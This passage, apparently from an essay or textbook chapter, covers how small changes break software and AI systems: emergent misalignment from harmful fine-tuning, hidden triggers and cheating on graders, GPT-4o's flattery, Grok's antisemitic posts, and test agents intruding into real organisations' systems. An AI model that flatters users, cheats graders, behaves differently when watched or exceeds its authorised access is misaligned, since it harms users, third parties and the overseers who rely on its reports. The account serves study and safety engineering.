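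Several of the devices in this section could have contained the fault. The program that checked the file before release used the same wrong number, 21, so it didn't detect the error. The sensor had no input fuse, a check that would have rejected the read. With a staged release, the first few machines would have crashed soon after receiving the file. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

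CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Computers that crashed each time they started could not reliably download the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July. A rollback therefore needs a part of the system that still works after the failure and can fetch or restore the old version.

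CrowdStrike has since added release stages for these files, with a waiting period between stages, and lets customers decide when to receive them. It also corrected the number of inputs and added the missing check. Releasing the files in stages delays protection, because they exist to stop new attacks, and a customer who waits a day for one is exposed for that day.

Staged release also catches some faults better than others. It works well for faults like the one in the CrowdStrike file, which appeared within minutes. If a fault affects one computer in 10,000, a first group of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including an affected computer. A fault that takes time to appear can pass every stage. If the pharmacy had belonged to a chain that tried the new ticket program in one branch for three days, the other branches would have installed it before the first screen showed 000.

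### When recovery spreads the failure

On 15 January 1990, one of AT&T's long-distance telephone switches in New York detected a minor fault and reset itself. The reset took a few seconds and was a normal precaution, similar to rejuvenation. The switch sent neighbouring switches a message that it was out of service, then began sending them calls again once it had recovered. Each neighbour then updated its records to show that the New York switch was working.

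In December, AT&T had installed new software on all 114 of these switches to speed up the handling of certain messages. The new version had a fault that mattered only when a switch received two messages from a recovering neighbour within about a hundredth of a second. The second message then damaged data in the receiving switch, which detected the damage and reset itself, as its designers intended. When it recovered, it sent pairs of messages to its own neighbours, and some of those reset too. The resets continued across the network for nine hours, and about half of attempted calls failed. Engineers stopped the resets by reducing the number of messages.

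Each switch had checked its data, stopped cleanly and restarted from a good state. These steps would have contained a fault in one switch, but here each switch's recovery triggered the fault in the next. The backup processors in the switches ran the same software and failed in the same way. A staged release might not have revealed the problem, since the new version had run everywhere for about a month without serious trouble. But if AT&T had left the old version on some switches for longer, those switches could have kept carrying calls while the others reset.

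Designers can also remove a safeguard because they believe software has made it unnecessary. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. It made X-rays by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which had to be between the beam and the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had *hardware interlocks*, independent circuits that blocked the beam if the parts were in the wrong position. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left most of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it adapted from older machines.

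Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, and at least three of them died from their injuries. In two cases, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, the operator selected X-rays by mistake, then changed the entry to electrons within about eight seconds. The software was still setting the machine's magnets and missed part of the correction, so the machine fired the strong beam with no target in its way. In another case, a counter that could not go above 255 returned to zero at the wrong moment, and the software skipped a check on the position of the machine's parts.

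Leveson, who investigated the accidents with Clark Turner, reported that the fault behind the Tyler overdoses was also in the Therac-20. Years of safe treatment with the older machine were therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together, but little evidence about the software alone. A physicist in Chicago had noticed that fuses on a Therac-20 tended to blow whenever a new class of students began using it. The students were triggering the fault by entering settings in unusual ways and correcting them, but he connected the fuses with the software only after he heard about the deaths in Texas.

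## What small changes do to trained models

Modules, fuses and reserve controllers rely on boundaries that people drew between the parts of a program. Training, by contrast, adjusts a model's parameters together, so the best value for one depends on the others. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, summed up the consequence as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper applied the phrase to a model's inputs, its training data and almost every setting of the training procedure.

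### One input fewer

Suppose the delivery firm trains a model to estimate a parcel's handling cost from its weight, x1, and its volume, x2. The firm measures each input relative to its average and scales it to have a variance of 1. The true cost, also relative to its average, is x1 + x2. Heavy parcels tend to be bulky, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8. With enough data, training produces a model that multiplies each input by 1, adds the results and gets every cost right.

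Then the volume scanner breaks, and the firm retrains the model on x1 alone. Training now sets w to minimize the average squared difference between w × x1 and x1 + x2. This error is (1 − w)² + 1.6(1 − w) + 1, which is smallest when w = 1.8. The number multiplying x1 has nearly doubled, though nobody edited it, because x1 now has to account for volume as well.

The new model still accounts for 90% of the variation in cost, so most customers would notice little. A set of dumbbells that is two units heavier than average but of average volume costs 2 units more than average to handle, while the new model's estimate is 3.6. If the firm later takes on a gym supplier and the correlation drops to 0.2, the best value of w becomes 1.2, and the unchanged model is then wrong for many more parcels.

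The slogan is an exaggeration if taken literally. In this example w is 1 plus the correlation, so removing an input unrelated to x1 would leave w at 1. Sculley and colleagues say that no inputs are really independent, which is probably true but doesn't help predict whether a given change will matter.

They also warn that correcting an input can do harm. If the firm's scales had always read 5% low, the model would have learned to compensate, and repairing the scales would make its estimates too high until somebody retrained it. Improving one model in a group that votes can also make the group less accurate, if that model's remaining mistakes coincide more often with the other models' mistakes.

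### Better on average, worse for some

A developer usually judges a new version of a model by its accuracy on a fixed set of test cases. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. The new version corrects 70 of the 100 errors but gets 50 of the 900 wrong, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92% even though one in 18 of the answers that used to be right is now wrong. Each of those 50 cases is a *negative flip*, a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

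The two accuracy figures are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 80 broken cases. To find the actual number, a developer has to compare the versions case by case, as in regression testing. The new version is worse for a customer whose work consists mostly of the 50 broken cases, even though average accuracy improved.

Measurements from 2026 show why average scores are a poor guide to how a change affects a language model. In TensorBench, the second version of Codex completed more tasks than the first, but its patches broke existing tests more often. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 mostly harmful or incorrect datasets. Average scores for knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions moved by less than two percentage points in six of the eight models, but harmful or untruthful answers became more common in five of those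 six. Neither study directly counted negative flips, and the second used data chosen to cause problems, so they don't show how many answers an ordinary update breaks.

Two models can also score the same on a test because the data do not determine which is right. If weight and volume had always risen and fallen together in the firm's records, x1 + x2, 2 × x1 and 2 × x2 would all have fitted perfectly, but for the dumbbells they give 2, 4 and 0. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this *underspecification*. They found models that performed equally well on the usual test but differently under new conditions, such as images from another type of camera. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, gives the example of models that identify dogs in snow as wolves because they rely on the background.

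Later work on language models has found much the same. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 openly available models on insecure code, training each one twice with different *seeds*, or sets of random numbers. Three of the models became significantly more harmful on unrelated questions with one seed but not with the other. A developer who trained one of these three only once could have found either result.

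### Insecure code and harmful answers

Schreiber and Goldstein were testing a result that Betley and colleagues had reported in 2025 and published in Nature in January 2026. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming tasks. Each answer contained a security hole that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The team then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

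According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as it was trained to do, in more than 80% of cases. It also gave harmful answers to about 20% of the unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. In some answers, it said that AI should enslave humans. In another, it advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman.

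Researchers call a model *misaligned* when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers intended, and they call this spread from a narrow task to unrelated ones *emergent misalignment*. Betley's team also found it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *La scienza dimostra come l’intelligenza artificiale può diventare malvagia* (2026), on the Italian site MeteoWeb, gives a second-hand figure of up to 50% for the rate in the more capable GPT-4.1.

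*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two controls the team used. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code was not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on the same insecure answers also did not produce it when the user's request explained that the code was for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The second control is more informative because the answers were identical and only the requests differed.

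The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out. The effect is still there at 6%, but anyone who quotes the 20% figure should add that it applies to those eight questions.

### Where the effect appears

Researchers at OpenAI soon reproduced it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, and the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance gave suggestions such as robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder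 to catch by reading through the data, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

They got a similar result with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens the ones a grader scores highly. When the grader rewarded incorrect answers, the model, o3-mini, also became misaligned outside the subject of the training.

Other models are much less susceptible to misalignment from training on insecure code. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model scored the results. Because any fine-tuning can do some harm, the researchers compared versions trained on insecure code with versions trained on secure code. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models showed it with both random seeds. Those two were the largest instruction-trained models,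 with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, and overall the effect grew with model size (correlation 0.67). Training on reckless medical advice produced misalignment in all 12 models they tried it on. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code has this effect only on versions specialised for programming.

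Domingues and colleagues used more questions, 3,202 in all, to test eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. They also used a finer measure, dividing the increase in bad answers for each behaviour by the largest increase possible. If a model deceived in 60% of its answers before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, the shift would be 0.2 out of a possible 0.4, or 0.5. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets.

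| Model (parameters in billions) | Average shift, eight behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 (14) | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3 (70) | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3 (12) | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3 (4) | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 (32) | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4 (31) | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
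| Qwen3.8 (27) | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

The table shows no clear relation between a model's size and how much it changed. This conflicts only slightly with Schreiber and Goldstein's results for insecure code, because they found consistent effects only above 200 billion parameters and the largest model in the table has 70 billion. However, they found an even stronger relation to size with medical advice, and the table shows nothing similar. The two newest models changed least, but Qwen3.8 may owe its result to the fine-tuning method, which left much of its unusual internal structure untouched. Ministral's large shift may partly reflect a loss of ability. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, which is a serious limitation because the seed greatly affected Schreiber and Goldstein's results.

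The standard test, Betley's eight questions, misses many changes in behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no harmful answers to those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

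### Three explanations

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in GPT-4o's *activations*, the numbers a model calculates between input and output. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break these down into 2.1 million recurring patterns, and checked which patterns grew stronger after the harmful fine-tuning. They narrowed the list to 1,000, then to the ten that most strongly controlled the harmful answers, and called the most effective one the "toxic persona". The original model began to give harmful answers when they added this pattern to its activations, and the fine-tuned models gave fewer when they subtracted it.

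On this account, a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of speaker from a huge body of text, and bad examples later strengthen the unpleasant ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four open models. Strengthening a single pattern raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. A search of a million web documents for text connected with these patterns found recurring stories about villains and domination.

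Giordani proposes that fine-tuning on insecure code partly undoes earlier training meant to make a model helpful and harmless, rather than producing something new. He compared three versions of one Qwen model: before that earlier training, after it, and after fine-tuning on insecure code. The first and third versions assigned similarly high probabilities to a sample answer about killing dangerous people, while the second assigned it a much lower one. Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that the best-behaved models deteriorated most fits this account, although they caution that such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

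Wang and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of this idea. They repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Changing the pretraining does not seem to help either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that all four of its models became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning, including one whose pretraining data had made misaligned answers much rarer before the fine-tuning.

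For the third explanation, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a model's answers change most on questions that resemble the fine-tuning data. They recorded the unmodified model's activations for 822 questions from real chatbot conversations and measured how far these were from the average for the fine-tuning examples. After fine-tuning, the nearer questions got more harmful answers. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, against −0.07 before fine-tuning. It would be weaker for single questions, because the researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of the model that worked best.

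They also rewrote datasets in another format without changing the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer code. The test questions look like requests for advice, so the code version should resemble them less. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% when the format changed. In another test, they took the pattern that seemed to cause misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model then gave harmful answers more often.

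This is good evidence against a single internal switch that every bad dataset flips. Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation altogether, partly because a model that has only been told to play an evil character shows no relation between distance and harm. That conclusion seems too strong. Wang and colleagues raised and lowered the rate of harmful answers by adjusting one pattern, so the pattern affects them, even if it isn't the only cause. Distance may determine which questions are affected, and the patterns may determine what the answers are like.

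### Repairs that pass the test

Several remedies seem to take little extra work, including stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually mastered the task before it became misaligned. In one run, the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had acquired 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. This was never possible with medical advice, because misalignment appeared early on their test, along with the skill.

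Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repaired a misaligned model with about 200 harmless examples. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misalignment also disappeared after a few good examples, but this was largely due to a difference in answer length. The OpenAI result may have a different cause, but anyone who repeats it should keep the answer lengths equal.

The repair may work only on the test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, as a company might do by accident. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers asked the same questions but added an instruction to write each answer inside a short Python template, like those in the insecure code, the rate rose to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1 it was 31.2%.

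Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful examples showed a similar result. They gave aligned answers to standard questions but misaligned ones after a cue related to code. Betley's second control also looks less reassuring now, because GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code "for education" becomes misaligned if the test question mentions an educational purpose.

A third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds a statement to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable in that setting. Models trained this way showed no misalignment on the standard tests, but the statement itself could bring it back, and so could harmless statements of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. Dubiński and colleagues still consider the remedies useful because they also reduced misalignment after a cue.

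Sometimes the bad behaviour spreads only to situations that resemble the training. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes research from August 2026 in which Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude on badly designed graded tasks, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks, but elsewhere it refused harmful requests as reliably as the ordinary version. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and let it see the grader, it carried out harmful requests too.

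### A word in the prompt

These experiments also show how much the wording of a prompt can matter. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user wrote about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user wrote about a fishing trip instead. Testing only the first prompt, however many times, would not have revealed the problem.

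A programmer can find the limit in the delivery firm's price comparison by reading that line of code. A model trained on the fish recipes has no such line to read, and the researchers knew which word to try only because they had written the recipes. They also built the dataset to produce this effect, so the 8.7% is not an estimate of how often an ordinary model's answers depend on one word.

Changes to a question that preserve its meaning can also affect a model's answer. Li and colleagues found that paraphrasing questions or adding random characters to them shifted how harmful the answers were. The distance measure did not reliably predict these shifts, but a more detailed measure, fitted separately to each fine-tuning dataset, predicted them moderately well.

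### Different answers to the same prompt

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. It produces text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. For each position, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next position, so one different pick can change everything after it.

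This makes regressions harder to recognise. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly 90% of the time. If a tester asks every question twice without changing the model, about 90 questions will get a right answer followed by a wrong one. These look like negative flips but are due to chance. To identify a real regression, the tester has to ask both the old and new versions of a model each question many times and compare how often they answer correctly.

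Rare failures take even more repetition to find. If 2% of the answers to a question are harmful, a tester who asks it 100 times has a 13% chance of seeing none. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, note that people cannot assure such systems in the yes-or-no terms of classical safety engineering. Testers can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate, as they do for other software, but only for the kinds of prompt they have tried.

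A developer can switch off the random draw so that the software always takes the most probable token. *Planning for Mistakes* describes most trained models as deterministic in use, meaning they repeat the same mistake for the same input. In practice, language models often don't, because of rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

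A company's computers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which they add numbers. This changes the results only slightly, but that is enough to change which of two almost equally probable tokens comes first. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with the random draw switched off, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the size of the group, all 1,000 answers were the same. The variation therefore came from the software that runs the model, and engineers can remove it if they accept slower processing.

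### What models tolerate

Rounding a model's parameters rarely makes its answers much worse, so developers often store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which leaves 16 possible values instead of 65,536. OpenAI released its open GPT-OSS models in 2025 with most of their parameters in roughly this form. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) reported that at least half the parameters of very large language models could also be set to zero, without retraining, with little loss of accuracy.

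Few written programs would still work after losing half their instructions, and in experiments by Schulte and colleagues, most variants failed after a single random edit. A model adds up thousands of small contributions at each step, and rounding errors partly cancel. If 10,000 contributions are each off by one unit in a random direction, the total is typically off by about 100 units, not 10,000. In this sense, trained models are less brittle than written programs. A single parameter seldom determines whether the whole model works, the way one character did in DSC's telephone software.

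This tolerance has two limits. Developers mostly measure it with average scores, which can hide negative flips. It also applies to errors that have no common direction, or to the removal of parameters, even billions of them, chosen because they matter little. Fine-tuning shifts many parameters together in whatever direction makes the training examples more probable, so the effects add up instead of cancelling. According to Domingues and colleagues, other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with the smallest possible version of a common fine-tuning method. This version leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds comparatively few new ones, but the resulting model can still give dangerous advice.

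That makes a trained model harder to change safely than its tolerance suggests. The pharmacy's programmer could have found the three-digit limit by reading the screen module. A developer who fine-tunes a model can examine its activations, but so far this has produced competing explanations, not a list of the answers that will change. To find those answers, she has to ask the model questions. Dubiński and colleagues found the harmful answers with questions that imitated training data they knew was bad, but a company that does not know which of its examples are bad would not know what to imitate.

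## Small changes that went wrong in deployed AI services

Companies that run AI services change them constantly, and they have the same difficulty knowing which questions to ask. Several have published reports on changes that went wrong.

### Flattery from GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small training adjustments separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

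Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. But no release test measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users rather than be candid, and OpenAI relied on the users' reactions.

The released model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, early use and feedback over the weekend had made it clear to OpenAI that something was wrong. That night the company edited the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The whole episode lasted about five days. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to hold back a model that behaves badly even if trial users like it.

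OpenAI's early explanation is that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a hypothetical example, suppose training scores a candid answer 3 points above a flattering one, and two changes each cut that lead by 2 points. With either change alone, the candid answer still wins by 1 point, but with both, the flattering answer wins by 1.

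The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI published no measurements to support it. Since nobody was testing for sycophancy, each change could have looked beneficial while making the model more sycophantic, and the new reward alone may have caused most of the increase. The user trial was also a weak check, because it measured much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to get.

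### A reward for goblins

OpenAI traced a later, mostly comic case in more detail. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to answers with such metaphors.

No test score dropped after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, but users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The rise did not look alarming, but GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more often. OpenAI then found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which makes the word nearly 80 times as common per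 response there as elsewhere.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. But during training, creature words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI suggests that the pattern also spread because developers reuse model-written answers as training examples. As in emergent misalignment, training for one situation changed behaviour in others, though here the result was harmless.

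OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. That model had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent to suppress the goblins. A habit that a model has learned is harder to remove than a faulty line of code, because it can return through the data that developers use to train the model's successors.

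### Old instructions in Grok

Grok is a chatbot from xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that runs before the language model. The update accidentally added old instructions to Grok's prompt. One described Grok as not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and others told it to reflect the tone of a post and reply like a human.

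xAI (2025) says that it normally tests a new language model by itself and then tests it again with Grok's instructions and tools connected. The statement does not say whether this update went through either test. Testing the model alone could not have revealed the problem, because the model had not changed. As with Cloudflare's permission change, the failure appeared in a part that nobody had edited.

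After an update, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Staff noticed on the morning of 8 July, and xAI switched the replies off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. Staff experimented with Grok's instructions, including removing some of them, and identified three lines as the main cause. The company deleted the old instructions, simulated the conversations that had gone wrong, added monitoring and further checks before release, and published the new instructions.

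This explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also edited Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims. xAI does not mention that edit in its statement. It also says the old lines made Grok echo extremist posts, but Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. Both edits may have contributed, and xAI published no test that separates their effects.

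Deleting the instructions also did not delete what Grok had already posted. A week later, xAI said that its new model, Grok 4, searched the web when users asked for its surname and found a popular joke about "MechaHitler" (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI had to change the instructions again.

### Gradual losses of quality in Claude

Anthropic took weeks to find three faults that made its Claude models worse for only some users and only some of the time. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes these faults, which were in the software that runs the models. One fault, which began on 5 August 2025, sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones. Another, which began on 25 August, was a wrong setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an English answer might contain a word of Thai.

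The third fault came from a repair. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround because the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Parts of the calculation used different numbers of digits, so they disagreed about which token was most probable. In August 2025, the engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. However, it had also been hiding a compiler fault that nobody knew about. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, depending partly on how many requests the computer was processing together. Removing code that seemed unnecessary therefore caused a failure, as keeping unneeded code had on Ariane 5.

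Anthropic's usual checks, including standard tests, spot checks and a trial with a small group, missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but at first the complaints looked like normal variation. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4's requests in the worst hour. Complaints rose sharply, but staff did not immediately connect them with that change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

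Anthropic reversed or corrected the changes during September, though the routing correction reached every platform only in the middle of the month. The problems lasted about six weeks. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run tests continuously on the live service.

Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, all of which had passed internal checks:

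| Date | Change | What the checks had shown | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Less reasoning by default, to shorten delays | Slightly worse results, much shorter delays | 7 April |
| 26 March | Deleting old reasoning after an hour's inactivity | No fault in code reviews or several kinds of test | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction to write less | No regressions in several weeks of testing | 20 April |

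The second change was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but an ordinary programming bug made it do so again at every later step of the session. Claude therefore kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed that it was forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and staff took more than a week to find the cause.

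The new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually to 100 words in its final answer. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each one, and one test showed a 3% drop. The company now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. It also promised to gradually release any change that might reduce quality, and said that more of its staff would use the public version.

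The word limit did harm only because of how the models responded to it, and no programmer could have predicted that response by reading the instruction. Willison (2026) concluded that the models themselves were not to blame, which is true in the sense that nobody had changed their parameters.

### When the system can act

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a mistake in how it and a partner had set up some tests. In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional computer network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Nobody checked every possible connection beforehand or monitored the tests as they ran.

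According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic discovered the six test runs involved only when it reviewed 141,006 runs, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. A later search found a fourth incident, from January, so the mistake had gone undetected for about six months.

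This case differs from the others because the systems could act on other computers. When Anthropic's software sent a request to the wrong server in 2025, the user got a worse answer but could ignore it. In these tests, a false statement in the prompt and an open connection led to intrusions into computers whose owners were not involved and could not refuse.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of the incidents. At first it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that everything they reached was part of a simulation. Anthropic (2026) revised that view in September, after researchers restarted one model, Mythos 5, from various points in its record and gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.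 The company now thinks the models were biased towards explaining such evidence away and were reckless in pursuing their task.

Anthropic still believes that properly isolated machines would have prevented the incidents. Both explanations can be true, because Avižienis and colleagues' definition of a fault leaves room for judgement about which cause to blame. Anthropic has added tests for this behaviour, set requirements for partners, and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In October, the company reported more unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government bodies, and said it had moved some tests offline (Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

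### Why the checks missed the problems

The two OpenAI cases came from training. Grok's behaviour came from instructions that a software fault had added. Claude's problems in 2025 were ordinary software faults, and Claude Code had one of those, a badly chosen setting and a harmful instruction. In the cybersecurity tests, a set-up error exposed a weakness in the models, and Anthropic could not find a single cause for that weakness in their training.

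Ordinary software faults are easiest to notice when they stop a service. OpenAI (2026) reported that an incompatible configuration update on 25 July 2026 disrupted ChatGPT and other services for two periods totalling about 85 minutes. Users saw errors, which a company can count automatically. The 2025 faults in Claude lasted for weeks because slightly worse answers are hard to tell from normal ones.

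Tests can miss such a decline even if they measure the right thing. Suppose Claude normally answered 90% of test questions correctly, but only 80% when a request went to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, as in early August, overall accuracy would fall by 0.08 percentage points, far less than the one point or so by which the score on a 1,000-question test typically varies by chance. Even in the worst hour, accuracy would have fallen by only 1.6 points, and only a test run on the live service could have shown the fall.

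In other cases, nobody was measuring what went wrong. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had conflicting signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. Trying a new version on a few users first did not help much, because neither company saw a clear sign of trouble in the early results. Both companies have since added tests that should catch the same problems if they return, but nobody knew to write those tests until something had gone wrong.

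These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to publish, in most cases after public complaints. Companies have little reason to report on an edited instruction that caused no trouble, so the accounts can't show how often small changes go wrong. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and its report on sycophancy covers one of them. The explanations may also be wrong, as Anthropic found within six weeks when it re-examined its own records. Outsiders can't check the explanations for OpenAI's flattery or Grok's posts in the same way, because they have neither the records nor the old versions.

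## Which design constraints carry over to AI systems

Design rules for written programs can limit the harm from faults nobody has found yet, which tests written after a failure rarely do. But each rule relies on a property of the program, and trained models have only some of these properties.

### What the rules need

Most checks need a specification. The delivery firm can state exactly what its price program must do, but nobody has written down what a chatbot must do with every question. Its developers use examples and rewards instead, and for GPT-4o one of those rewards was users' approval, which is a poor substitute for good advice. Giving the model a narrower job helps. A medical advice service, for instance, has no reason to answer questions about hacking, so its designers can block them. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised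 2025) points out that engineers can list the hazards of a system with one function. For a general-purpose language model, they would have to consider every job and setting.

Rules about modules work only if people can understand each part separately. Training sets a model's parameters together, so the model contains no module that hides a single decision. Researchers have linked some clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this is still some way from the understanding they require. The rules do apply to the software around a model. If a model that drafts replies to customers has no permission to change prices, fine-tuning cannot give it that permission.

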